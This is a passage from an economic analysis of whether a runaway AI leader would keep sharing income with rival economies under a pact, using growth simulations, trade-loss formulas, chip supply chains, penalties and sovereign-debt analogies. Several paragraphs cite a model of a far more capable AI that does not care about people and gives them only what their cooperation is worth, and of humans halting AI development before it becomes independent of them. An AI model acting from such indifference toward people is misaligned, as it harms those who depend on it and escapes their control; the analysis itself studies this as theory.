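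Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before its rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machinery, so the company's would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year when AI first matches human abilities, though it later judged faster doubling more plausible because AI would keep improving before the nine months began. The company would also have to stop its government from intervening. A firm would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals.

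Even a large lead might shrink once the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Forethought suggests a leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If the leader produced 90 per cent of world output and claimed the same share of the solar system's resources, its lead would become permanent.

### When a lead feeds on itself

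Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models when a lead shrinks and when it grows. The model follows two blocs, a leader and a follower, and measures three gaps between them:

- *T*, the gap in the quality of their AI
- *D*, the gap in how widely they use it
- *H*, the gap in their computing hardware

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are equal. The leader begins with a head start lasting between 3 and 24 months, after which the gaps follow their own course. When hardware is plentiful, the first two change at the rates

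$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-aT+bD,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=cT-eD$$

The constants *a* and *e* measure how quickly each gap closes through copying and catching up. *b* measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and *c* measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. If *a* and *e* are both positive, the lead still grows whenever $bc>ae$, because learning and use reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up.

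A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI. The hardware gap closes at a rate *f*, but the leader spends part of its extra income on more hardware, at a rate *m*. If investment responds quickly to income, the lead grows when $bm>a(f-m)$. Sytsma gives an example with *a*, *e* and *f* at 0.15, *b* at 0.2, *c* at 0.4 and *m* at 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead grows, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. With scarce hardware it shrinks, because $bm$ is 0.01 and $a(f-m)$ is 0.015. If the leader learned more from use or reinvested more, its lead could grow even with scarce hardware.

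Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the percentage that ended in each way, with a range for fast and slow investment.

| Length of head start | Lead tends to vanish | Lead tends to grow, but stays under a hundredfold | Leader becomes at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
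| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

A longer head start makes the final gap larger but barely changes how often the lead disappears. In the middle group, the leader's income averages only about 30 per cent more than the follower's after 20 years, so a lead that will keep growing can look harmless for a long time.

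These percentages aren't forecasts, and they depend heavily on Sytsma's assumption that *a* can be negative, which means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI still faster. Sytsma treats all values from 0.30, at which the technology gap would halve in a little over two years, to −0.50 as equally likely. In about five eighths of the simulations, *a* is therefore negative, and in this model the lead then always tends to grow. Sytsma derived the −0.50 from estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research, assuming that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up never reaches the follower.

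Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing lead in technology. The other 82 were about one in 18 of the roughly 1,500 simulations in which copying always eroded the technology gap. Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development therefore has reason to expect extreme dominance far less often than it occurs in the table.

In the earlier example, a leader unsure whether its lead was permanent stopped honouring the pact's equal split once it put the chance of permanence above about 26 per cent. If it treated a hundredfold gap as permanent and took Sytsma's percentages as probabilities, it would refuse an equal split from the start. If it believed that copying would always erode its lead, the one-in-18 figure would put the chance well below 26 per cent. Even then, losing the lead would only make the two sides equal again, and the leader would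 get nothing from the insurance unless the follower pulled ahead.

Sytsma also tests two packages of measures that the follower can take once the leader is five times richer. The first restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of new hardware. The second uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each package prevented within the 20 years.

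| Follower's response | Lead feeds on itself | Lead grows without that |
|---|---|---|
| Weak restrictions on chips and hardware | 3% | 30% |
| Medium restrictions | 6% | 68% |
| Strong restrictions | 12% | 93% |
| Exclusion from markets, at any strength | Under 1% | 10–19% |

If the follower imposes strong restrictions earlier, it prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps even when the lead is self-reinforcing, but that share falls quickly as the gap widens. Sytsma concludes that acting early often matters more than acting forcefully. The last column is based on only about 80 simulations.

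A leader could exploit this decline in the followers' leverage by sharing its gains while they could still slow it down and stopping once they no longer could. Its φ would be higher when it left the agreement than when it signed.

### What ending trade would cost

Sytsma's model has no explicit trade in goods, so it can't show how much the leader would lose in an embargo. Forethought gives an example in which the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. Every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level, but the United States would still have more than half of the total. Forethought didn't estimate the threefold fall from data.

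Trade raises American output by between 2 and 8 per cent, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare calculate, according to NBER's *How Large Are the U.S. Economy's Gains from Trade?* Without trade, the United States would keep between 93 and 98 per cent of its present output in the long run. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest American precedent is the embargo of 1807, when the government banned trade with Britain and France and output fell sharply, but the country was then mostly agricultural.

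The lasting loss is small because large economies make most of what they use. Trade economists often estimate it with

$$\text{fraction of income kept}=\lambda^{1/\varepsilon}$$

where λ is the share of spending that goes on home-made goods, and ε measures how easily buyers switch between home and foreign goods when prices change. With ε at 5, a common assumption, a country that buys 90 per cent of its goods at home keeps about 98 per cent of its income without trade. One that buys 80 per cent at home keeps about 96 per cent. This simple version would give a small loss for China too.

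But averages hide goods that are hard to replace. Suppose a country spends 5 per cent of its income on one essential good and makes only a tenth of what it uses. If each sector's share of spending stays fixed, losing imports of that good alone leaves it with $0.1^{0.05/\varepsilon}$ of its income, where $\varepsilon$ is the good's trade elasticity.

| How easily home-made versions replace imports (ε) | Income lost |
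|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 37% |

The same small purchase can therefore cost 2 per cent of income or more than a third. An AI leader that couldn't replace foreign chips would be near the bottom of the table at first and would move up as its own factories improved.

Followers also have to be willing to stop trading with the leader. di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) calculated the gains from trade with China by comparing the actual world with one in which China trades with nobody. The average gain was only 0.13 per cent, so the average country would lose little by shutting China out. But the gains differed greatly between countries, and those with the most to lose might refuse to join an embargo. The calculation also doesn't cover countries that have come to rely on a leader's AI. Their own companies would press them to keep buying it, and a leader that broke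 its promise might lose no trade at all.

### Chips

Computer chips are the clearest example of a good that the leader couldn't quickly replace. Forethought says that many essential steps in the supply chain happen in different countries, and that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips. Sytsma cites estimates that a new chip factory takes between 2.5 and 6.5 years to build, and a data centre between 1.25 and 5.5 years. A leader starting from nothing might need longer, because it would also have to acquire the machines and skills to run the factory.

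In the exchange that followed Forethought's essay, the reader also thought a company with vastly superior AI could copy ASML's machines in under six months by hiring away its staff and paying its suppliers more. Davidson expected many months of delay, because ASML built up its factories over years and keeps its secrets on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. He also pointed out that ASML could wait and sell to whichever rival came next. ASML would not have that option if rivals were years behind.

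A leader cut off from new chips could still run the ones it had, so its output would probably stagnate before it collapsed. Only countries that control the chip supply can use it as leverage. China doesn't control ASML or TSMC, so in a pact between the United States and China, an American leader could break its promise without losing either supplier. China could refuse to sell it parts, materials and consumer goods, but that would hurt the leader less than losing all its trading partners.

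The United States and its allies already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so if the AI leader were Chinese, they couldn't threaten to cut off the chips they already withhold. If the pact gave China those chips, China would lose more by leaving, at least until it could make them itself.

### A range for the go-alone fraction

To compare a short loss with a lasting one, take a leader with square-root preferences that keeps a fraction *x* of its income for the first *n* years after leaving and a fraction *y* from then on. Going it alone is worth as much to it as keeping a constant fraction

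$$\varphi=\left[(1-\beta^n)\sqrt{x}+\beta^n\sqrt{y}\right]^2$$

With a full recovery (*y* = 1), a threefold fall in income gives these values.

| Length of the fall | φ with β at 0.95 | φ with β at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 3 years | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5 years | 0.82 | 0.59 |

For a patient leader, losing two thirds of its income for a year is about as bad as losing 4 per cent of it permanently. A sudden embargo would hurt an impatient leader more, though that leader would be less willing to pay for insurance.

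The following cases combine short and lasting losses and set β at 0.95. The short losses are assumptions, while the lasting losses fall within Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's range for the United States.

| What happens when the leader leaves | Income lost at first | Income lost for good | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The followers keep trading | None | None | 1.00 |
| All trade ends, and the leader has prepared | None | 2% | 0.98 |
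| All trade ends, and adjustment is quick | A third for 1 year | 5% | 0.93 |
| All trade ends, and the leader must rebuild its chip supply | Two thirds for 3 years | 5% | 0.84 |
| The same, but rebuilding is slow | Two thirds for 5 years | 8% | 0.76 |

If the followers stop trading, a reasonable range for φ is about 0.85 to 0.98, with 0.95 as a central value. The lasting loss alone would put φ between about 0.93 and 0.98, and lower values require a serious temporary loss as well. φ would fall below 0.85 only if the leader left while it still depended on foreign chips and then took many years to replace them. A leader that can choose when to leave would usually avoid this by building its own supply first. Forethought similarly argues that decoupling gradually would slow the leader's growth without ever reducing its output.

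Very fast growth could push φ below this range. Suppose leaving delays the leader's economy by one year. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader's output ends up 2 per cent lower than if it had stayed. If output doubles every two years, the gap is 29 per cent, and if it doubles every year, the gap is half. These gaps last as long as the fast growth does. Forethought considers a few weeks of slower growth a small sacrifice for dominance, which may be true for a leader that cares mainly about its share of the world economy. For a leader that cares about its own income, as the insurance models assume, a year's delay would be a large loss. But AI powerful enough to double the economy every year might also rebuild a supply chain much faster than people can.

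φ could also be above 1 if the pact held the leader back from something it wanted, such as most of the resources in space. The followers might still deter it from taking what is theirs. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

Because the leader can wait until it needs the followers least, a pact that has to last should be based on a value near the top of the range for how well the leader could do alone, even though that allows the followers only a small guaranteed share.

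## How large a share would a runaway leader keep paying?

A permanent leader would pay followers only to keep them trading with it, so the most it would pay depends on how much it would lose if they stopped. The calculations in this section are original illustrations, not published estimates. They leave out penalties and bonds, which could raise the share.

We set the leader's yearly income under cooperation to 1 and assume it is risk-neutral, so it values every unit of income equally. Each year has three steps.

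1. The followers trade with the leader, and the leader earns 1.
2. The leader pays them the guaranteed share *s*, or refuses.
3. If it refuses, the followers stop trading with it from the next year, and it earns only φ a year from then on.

A leader that stays in the pact keeps 1 − *s* every year. A leader that leaves keeps everything this year and gets φ in every later year. It stays if

$$\frac{1-s}{1-\beta}\;\ge\;1+\frac{\beta\varphi}{1-\beta}$$

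Multiplying both sides by 1 − β gives $1-s\ge 1-\beta+\beta\varphi$, and therefore

$$s\le\beta(1-\varphi)$$

Leaving costs the leader 1 − φ a year. It will pay up to that amount, reduced slightly because the followers' response comes a year after the breach. If they need *n* years to notice the breach, agree on a response and carry it out, the leader enjoys its full income for *n* years first, and the limit falls to

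$$s\le\beta^n(1-\varphi)$$

With β at 0.95, the largest share the leader would pay is as follows.

| Go-alone fraction φ | Followers react in 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 9.5% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.85 | 14.3% | 12.9% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.50 | 47.5% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 29.9% |

If the followers reacted within a year, the leader would pay between 2 and 14 per cent of its income for go-alone fractions between 0.85 and 0.98, the range estimated earlier. At the central value of 0.95, it would pay just under 5 per cent. It would agree to a nearly equal split only if leaving would permanently halve its income.

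Slow reactions by the followers reduce the payment much more if the leader is impatient. When the followers take five years to react instead of one, the payment falls by about a fifth if β is 0.95 and by nearly half if β is 0.85.

Risk aversion hardly changes these numbers. A leader with logarithmic preferences and a φ of 0.5 would pay 48.2 per cent instead of 47.5. No leader would pay more than 1 − φ for ever, whatever its preferences or patience, because that would leave it with less every year than it could earn alone.

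### Why this is a ceiling

The formula does not include the leader's total income, so a leader that became a thousand times richer would share the same percentage, as long as trade still added the same percentage to its income. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds something similar for an AI system that is far more capable than people. If the AI does not care about people, it gives them at most the fraction of its output that their cooperation adds. Making the AI more capable does not change this fraction, because its output grows in proportion with or without their help. The fraction falls only if the AI becomes less dependent on people.

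The formula gives the most a leader would pay, but followers might get much less. In Mohseni's model, a stronger party with nearly all the bargaining power gives the weaker one only what it needs to keep contributing or what it would have if talks failed, whichever is more. Followers willing to keep trading without payment might therefore receive nothing. Agreeing on the share before anyone leads could help them, because both sides would then know which refusal to pay would end trade.

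The limit also assumes that all the leader's suppliers stop together. If the leader could buy the same goods from someone outside the pact, its φ would be close to 1.

### Evidence from mines and oil fields

Governments that host foreign firms have faced a similar choice. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp 2008) models a government that could seize everything a foreign firm produces without any court stopping it, but would then have to run the project itself with poorer technology. In the long run, the government receives 1 − β times the whole output plus β times the profit it could make alone. An AI leader paying its maximum keeps the same weighted average, (1 − β) + βφ.

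In Opp's model the firm also has to spend money each year before it earns anything, so cooperation can collapse completely. With a discount factor of 0.75 and the production function in Opp's main example, the firm invests only if the government could make less than about half of the efficient profit on its own. Cooperation could collapse in the same way if followers had to spend money on the leader in advance. If supplying the leader cost them 3 per cent of the leader's income each year and its φ was 0.98, it would pay back at most 1.9 per cent, so they would stop supplying it.

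Some history fits this account. Bolivia announced a takeover of its gas industry after an election but abandoned the plan in 2006 because, Opp reports, it lacked the expertise. Opp also cites data on 563 expropriations between 1960 and 1979, in which mines, oil fields and utilities were at greater risk than manufacturing or trading firms, whose technology was harder to replace. Another possible explanation for this pattern is that trading firms, unlike mines, can leave.

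### When nobody knows φ exactly

The followers would have to guess how well the leader could do alone, and the leader would have a reason to exaggerate. Halac (2012) explains that the value of a relationship limits what either party can credibly promise to pay, and examines what happens when the parties aren't sure of that value. One danger is that the followers ask for too much.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the trade-off for a state that bargains without knowing how strong its rival is. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the state with less if it is, so the best offer usually carries some risk of war. Followers would face the same trade-off. Suppose they think φ is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.98. They could ask for 1.9 per cent, which the leader would accept in either case, or for 9.5 per cent, which it would accept only if φ was 0.90. If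 they lost nothing from an embargo, they would do better on average by asking for 9.5 per cent, and the pact would fail half the time. Losses from an embargo would make them more cautious.

### If the followers resume trade

An embargo hurts the followers too, so they might not keep it up for ever. The terms on which they resume trade matter more than the length of the embargo. If they insist that the leader start paying again, an embargo of *k* years saves the leader *k* + 1 payments, and the most it will pay is

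$$s\le(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta^k)}{1-\beta^{k+1}}$$

If they give up on the payments and simply resume trade, the leader never has to pay again, and the limit is only

$$s\le(1-\varphi)\,\beta(1-\beta^k)$$

With φ at 0.9 and β at 0.95, the limits are as follows.

| Length of the embargo | Payments restart with trade | Trade restarts without payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9% | 0.5% |
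| 3 years | 7.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 years | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 years | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| For ever | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The followers can therefore forgive a breach after a few years without losing much, provided they don't also forgive the payments. But their companies would want to resume trade on any terms, and a leader that expected them to give in after three years would pay less than 2 per cent.

Followers that end all cooperation at once have nothing left to withhold if the leader takes more. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, describe an American law that required the president to suspend aid to countries that seized American property without compensation. The United States used it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka took over several American companies' oil distribution businesses. Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the other foreign businesses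 selling petroleum, because it had already lost the aid. Followers with factories or investments in the leader's territory might want to keep some trade going, so that they can still threaten to end it if the leader seizes those assets.

### When the damage is temporary

Leaving might hurt the leader badly for a few years and hardly at all after that. In Forethought's example, output falls to a third when trade ends suddenly. Suppose the leader's income stays at a third for *k* years and then returns to where it would have been. Leaving costs it two thirds of its income in each of those years, and staying costs it *s* every year for ever. It stays if

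$$\frac{s}{1-\beta}\le\frac23\left(\beta+\beta^2+\dots+\beta^k\right),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s\le\frac23\,\beta\,(1-\beta^k)$$

With β at 0.95, the leader would pay up to 3.2 per cent of its income to avoid one such year, 9.0 per cent to avoid three and 25 per cent to avoid ten.

Economic growth lowers these figures for a risk-neutral leader. Its payments rise with its income for as long as the pact lasts, but the embargo hurts it only in the early years, when its income is smaller. With growth of 3 per cent a year, the discount factor in the formula becomes 0.95 × 1.03, or about 0.979, and the limit for a three-year embargo falls from 9.0 to 4.1 per cent.

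The next table shows how the result depends on risk aversion. In every case the leader's income falls to a third for three years.

| Growth per year | Risk-neutral | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.9% | 13.8% |

A leader with logarithmic preferences would pay 13.8 per cent at any rate of growth. Losing two thirds of its income is equally bad for it whether it is poor or rich, and so is paying a fixed share, so growth doesn't change how the two compare. A leader twice as risk-averse would pay more as growth rose, from 21 per cent without growth to 28 per cent with growth of 3 per cent, because it would expect to be so rich later that its later payments would matter less to it.

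These results assume that a leader that leaves the pact catches up completely with where it would have been had it stayed. Forethought argues that an embargo would do little lasting harm to a leader growing very fast, because it would soon recover. If output doubled every year, a leader would need about 1.6 years to regain its old level after falling to a third of it. But it would have kept growing during that time had it stayed in the pact, so its income would still be only a third of what it would have been.

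If the leader never caught up, leaving would cost it more the faster output grew, as the previous section showed. To avoid falling one year behind for good, a leader with logarithmic preferences would pay 2.2 per cent of its income if output doubled every 30 years, 28 per cent if it doubled every two years and 48 per cent if it doubled every year. But if growth slowed as the leader approached the limits of technology, its output would eventually catch up with what it would have been had it stayed. Because the leader would expect this, the share it was willing to pay would fall well before then.

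A fast-growing leader might therefore pay almost nothing or nearly half its income, depending on whether it could make up lost time. Forethought suggests that a leader would decouple gradually, which points towards the lower end, because a leader that prepares well loses little time.

### When the leader prepares to leave

A leader can reduce its dependence on the followers while it is still in the pact, for example by building its own chip factories. Its go-alone fraction then rises from year to year. Let φ*ₜ* be the fraction of its income it would have in year *t* if it had already left. In any year, the leader stays only if the payments it still has to make are worth no more than the losses it would still suffer by leaving:

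$$s_t+\beta s_{t+1}+\beta^2s_{t+2}+\dots\;\le\;\beta(1-\varphi_{t+1})+\beta^2(1-\varphi_{t+2})+\dots$$

If the followers always ask for as much as the leader will bear, the two sides are equal every year. Subtracting β times next year's equation from this year's leaves

$$s_t=\beta(1-\varphi_{t+1})$$

So each year's payment is β times the next year's loss from leaving. Suppose leaving would initially cost the leader 20 per cent of its income, and this loss falls by two percentage points a year until it settles at 2 per cent.

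| Year | Loss if the leader is on its own next year | Payment this year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 14% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 6% | 5.7% |
| 8 and later | 2% | 1.9% |

At the start, all these payments together are worth about one year of the leader's income. A constant share of 5 per cent would be worth the same, but the leader would stop after the first payment, because it would then lose less by leaving than by making the remaining payments.

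The followers could ask for a whole year's income at the start, and the leader would accept if that secured their trade forever with no further payments. But the followers could threaten another embargo the next year and demand more, so a leader that foresaw this would refuse to pay so much in advance.

A pact based only on insurance would unravel if everyone knew when it would end. Nobody would pay in the last year, so nobody would have a reason to pay in the year before, and so on back to the start. Ligon and colleagues point out that penalties for breach prevent this. Similarly, a runaway leader pays this year to avoid losing trade next year, even if everyone knows that its payments will later end.

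An AI leader has to pay early, while it still needs the followers, because it is both the party that pays and the party tempted to break the deal. In foreign investment, the party tempted to break the deal is usually the host government, which receives the money. Thomas and Worrall show that an investor should delay payments to the government, because a government that expects more money later has more to lose by seizing the firm. The investor's own returns then decline over time. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) reports evidence of such delays from the largest companies' oil fields that started production between 1974 and 1999. In countries with weak institutions, investment, production and tax payments came two years later than in countries with strong ones.

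The leader also gains from becoming more self-sufficient, even if it never leaves. Raising φ by one percentage point lets it pay 0.95 percentage points less each year, which is worth 19 per cent of a year's income in total. It would therefore be willing to spend up to that much on a factory that only made leaving less costly. The factory would produce only what trade already provides, so the money would be wasted for the two sides combined.

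In Opp's model, when the government is nearly able to run the project alone, further improvement in that ability makes the firm invest less, and the government's income falls. An AI leader would face a similar limit on its gains from self-sufficiency if its followers had to invest in serving it.

The followers could slow the change by always having something new to offer. Thomas and Worrall cite chemical companies that built their foreign plants in stages, though this was less efficient, so that they had a further investment to offer when a government put pressure on them. Imperial Oil later divided a Canadian tar sands project into six stages for the same reason. Makers of chip equipment could offer the leader each new generation of machines only while it kept paying. That works only if the followers keep inventing things the leader can't make, which is unlikely if the leader has much better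 AI.

### Why followers might not wait

If payments are going to shrink, the followers may prefer to act while they are still strong. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war because the rising state cannot bind itself to honour a deal once it is stronger. This can happen even though both sides would always prefer some deal to fighting, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Powell (2004) finds the same problem in models of coups and secessionist civil wars.

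Suppose a follower would have a one-in-five chance of winning if it attacked this year, but from next year the leader will be too strong to beat. War would permanently destroy half the leader's income, and the winner would get the rest. With a discount factor β of 0.95, the leader's income stream is worth 20 years of income. Half of it is worth 10 years of income, so a one-in-five chance of winning that half is worth 2.

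The leader would pay a lot to avoid war. It could hand over all of this year's income and promise payments from next year. But with φ at 0.98, it will keep paying only 1.9 per cent of its income a year, which is worth about 0.36 years of income. The follower can therefore expect at most 1.36 years of income from peace but 2 from war, so it attacks. If the leader could bind itself to pay 10 per cent for ever, the follower would do as well from peace as from war, and the leader would have 18 years of income instead of 8.

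The example leaves out the losses the follower could suffer at home, which would be a powerful reason not to attack a nuclear state. It also assumes that the leader's strength grows suddenly. If the window for attack stayed open for several years, the leader would have to keep paying during that time.

Mohseni describes a less violent version, in which people can halt AI development before AI becomes independent of them. They halt it if they expect worse terms later, even though a different arrangement would leave both sides better off. A binding promise about the later terms would prevent this, and Mohseni argues that people should secure one while they can still halt the transition. Followers in an AI race also have the most to offer, and the most to threaten, early on.

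### From the leader's income to the world's

The guaranteed share is a fraction of the leader's income, so its importance to the followers depends on how much of the world economy the leader has. This table shows what a 5 per cent share would be worth if the leader produced anywhere from about a quarter of world output, as the United States does today, to nearly all of it.

| Leader's part of world output | Payment, as a percentage of world income | Increase in the followers' income |
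|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 12% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 495% |

The last row is misleading, because a leader that bought almost nothing from the followers would have a φ very close to 1 and little reason to pay 5 per cent.

The trade formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how φ changes as the leader grows. Without transport costs or other barriers, the share of its spending on home-made goods would equal its share of world output, *w*. Its go-alone fraction would then be $w^{1/\varepsilon}$, where ε is again the ease of replacing foreign goods. Real countries buy more at home than this, so the true payments would probably be lower. With β at 0.95, the most the leader would pay is as follows.

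| Leader's part of world output | Share *s* with ε at 5 | Increase in followers' income | Share *s* with ε at 1 | Increase in followers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.3% | 12% | 47.5% | 48% |
| 70% | 6.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 18% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 19% | 0.95% | 94% |

The leader pays a smaller and smaller share as it pulls ahead, and the followers' income rises by at most β/ε, however rich the leader becomes. That limit is 19 per cent when ε is 5. When ε is 1, meaning the leader finds foreign goods much harder to replace, the followers' income could almost double.

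This result is disappointing for a pact meant to insure against a runaway lead. A permanent leader that cares only about its own income pays for what the followers can sell it, so its payments grow with the followers' economy and not with its own gains. If the leader's economy grew a thousandfold while theirs stayed the same, their income would rise by at most 19 per cent with ε at 5. The exception would be a follower with something small but irreplaceable, such as the only factory able to make an essential part, since the leader's loss without it could far exceed the follower's income.

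### What a small share is worth

In the first section's example, with square-root preferences and even odds, a share of one tenth gave the rivals nearly two thirds of the benefit of an equal split. The next table shows the percentage of that benefit they get from smaller shares, and for a loser that would have some income without the pact.

| Guaranteed share *s* | The loser would otherwise have nothing | The loser would otherwise have a tenth of the total |
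|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 6% |
| 2% | 32% | 12% |
| 3% | 38% | 17% |
| 5% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 64% | 48% |

The benefit is much smaller if the loser has some income of its own, because the first few units matter most.

The shares in the middle column are also the hardest to obtain. A follower with no income has nothing to sell, so a leader would lose nothing by cutting it off, unless the follower controlled something the leader needed. Followers with a tenth of the total would have more bargaining power, but with ε at 5 they could expect a share of only about 2 per cent, which would give them 12 per cent of the benefit of full insurance.

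With enough growth, a party can end up with more than it started with even if its share shrinks. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk on how a much larger economy could reduce conflict, Drexler considers parties with logarithmic preferences whose total resources grow a thousandfold. Even if one party then took a very large share, everyone could still be far better off than before. If two parties began with 50 units each, the total would grow to 100,000, and a party that received only 1 per cent would have 1,000 units, 20 times its original amount.

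Keeping 99 per cent instead of everything would reduce the gain in the leader's logarithmic score by only about 0.13 per cent. AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which presents the same idea in writing, adds that some wants can be fully satisfied, that information can be shared without using it up, and that a party could easily lose more in a conflict than it would gain by taking almost everything.

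Mohseni accepts that growth makes the weaker party cheap to satisfy, but replies that a stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one still has no reason to satisfy it. The pact formula supports this, since a leader with logarithmic preferences and a constant φ pays at most $1-\varphi^\beta$ of its income, however rich it is. Great wealth makes both the payment and the loss of trade hurt less.

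Growth does help if the leader cares even slightly about the followers. Suppose it has logarithmic preferences and gives its own score a weight of 1 − *a* and theirs a weight of *a*. It then chooses the followers' part of the total, *x*, to maximise

$$(1-a)\ln(1-x)+a\ln x$$

and the answer is *x* = *a*. A leader that gave the followers a weight of 3 per cent would want them to have 3 per cent of the total, and would pay them that much without any threat. If they already had a tenth of the total, it would pay nothing. After a thousandfold expansion, 3 per cent would be 30 times as much as the whole world had before.

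Followers can't count on the leader to keep paying, because rivals may care as much about being ahead of each other as about being rich. A leader that wanted the largest lead would see every payment as a loss, even if it could easily afford it. It might even accept an embargo that lowered its own income, as long as the followers lost more.

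## Can penalties and pledged assets raise that share?

A permanent leader with a go-alone fraction of 0.95 pays just under 5 per cent of its income to keep its trade. To get more, followers must ensure that the leader would lose something besides trade if it left. That extra loss is the penalty, *P*, measured in years of the leader's income. As before, the calculations are original illustrations, and the leader is risk-neutral unless stated otherwise.

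A leader that leaves still keeps everything this year and a fraction φ of its income in later years, but now it also loses *P*. It stays if

$$\frac{1-s}{1-\beta}\;\ge\;1+\frac{\beta\varphi}{1-\beta}-P$$

and multiplying by 1 − β gives

$$s\le\beta(1-\varphi)+(1-\beta)P$$

With β at 0.95, each year of the leader's income added to the penalty raises the share by 5 percentage points. Suppose the followers want 20 per cent and φ is 0.95. Trade accounts for 4.75 points, so the penalty has to supply the other 15.25. That requires a *P* of about 3, which means the leader would have to expect to lose about three years of its entire income.

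| Share wanted | Penalty needed, φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 years | 0.1 years | None |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | None |
| 20% | 3.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 9.6 years | 9.1 years | 7.2 years |

Growth in the leader's income raises the penalty needed to keep it sharing, because its future payments grow too. For a 20 per cent share, the penalty rises from three years of income with no growth to seven at 3 per cent annual growth and about 60 at 5 per cent. An impatient leader is easier to deter, because the penalty comes at once while most of the payments it would escape are far in the future. With a discount factor (β) of 0.85 and no growth, a penalty of about one year of income is enough.

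The leader also has to believe that the followers will impose the penalty. If it sees only a one-in-three chance that they will, they have to threaten a loss of nine years of income to have the same effect as a certain loss of three.

### Would the followers keep up an embargo?

φ already includes the lasting loss of trade, so only an embargo's additional damage counts as a penalty. To support a 20 per cent share, the embargo would have to cut the leader's income to a third of normal for about six years, after which income would settle at 5 per cent below normal. If the deep cut lasted three years instead, it would support a 13 per cent share.

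Few embargoes are complete, and even a little remaining help to an offender can reduce how much sharing the parties can sustain. Saunders (2007), in *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection*, studies parties that punish a breach less harshly than they could. In one example, two parties with logarithmic preferences take turns earning two thirds and one third of a fixed total. With a discount factor of 0.75, the threat to end all sharing for good supports an equal split. If an offender instead still gets enough help to raise its share in bad periods from 33 to 36 per cent of the total, and gives up the same amount in good periods, the best split the parties can sustain is 55 to 45.

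Full exclusion would produce the same 55 to 45 split if the discount factor were 0.64. So an outsider who saw rivals sharing incompletely could not tell whether they were impatient or expected only mild punishment. Saunders proves more generally that almost any division is the best available under some punishment, as long as the division uses up the total and always leaves each party at least as well off as going it alone.

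### Why a leader with savings fears exclusion less

Even complete exclusion from future insurance may not deter a party that can save. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that a small country's reputation for repaying cannot support any lending to it, and that lenders need direct sanctions.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, give a simple version of the proof. A government can fund a project every other year. One unit invested returns, say, 1.5 units a year later. Foreign bankers lend the government that unit at an interest rate that matches its discount factor of 0.95, so it owes about 1.05 units.

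1. If it repays, it keeps 0.45 units and borrows again when the project next needs money.
2. If it defaults, it has all 1.5 units. It deposits 0.95 with another bank and keeps 0.55.
3. A year later the bank returns the deposit with interest, which comes to exactly one unit, just when the project needs it.

The government never has to borrow again, so losing its reputation doesn't hurt it. The general argument starts from the point when the country's debt is largest. From then on the country pays back more than it receives, so it would do better to default and put those payments into its own account.

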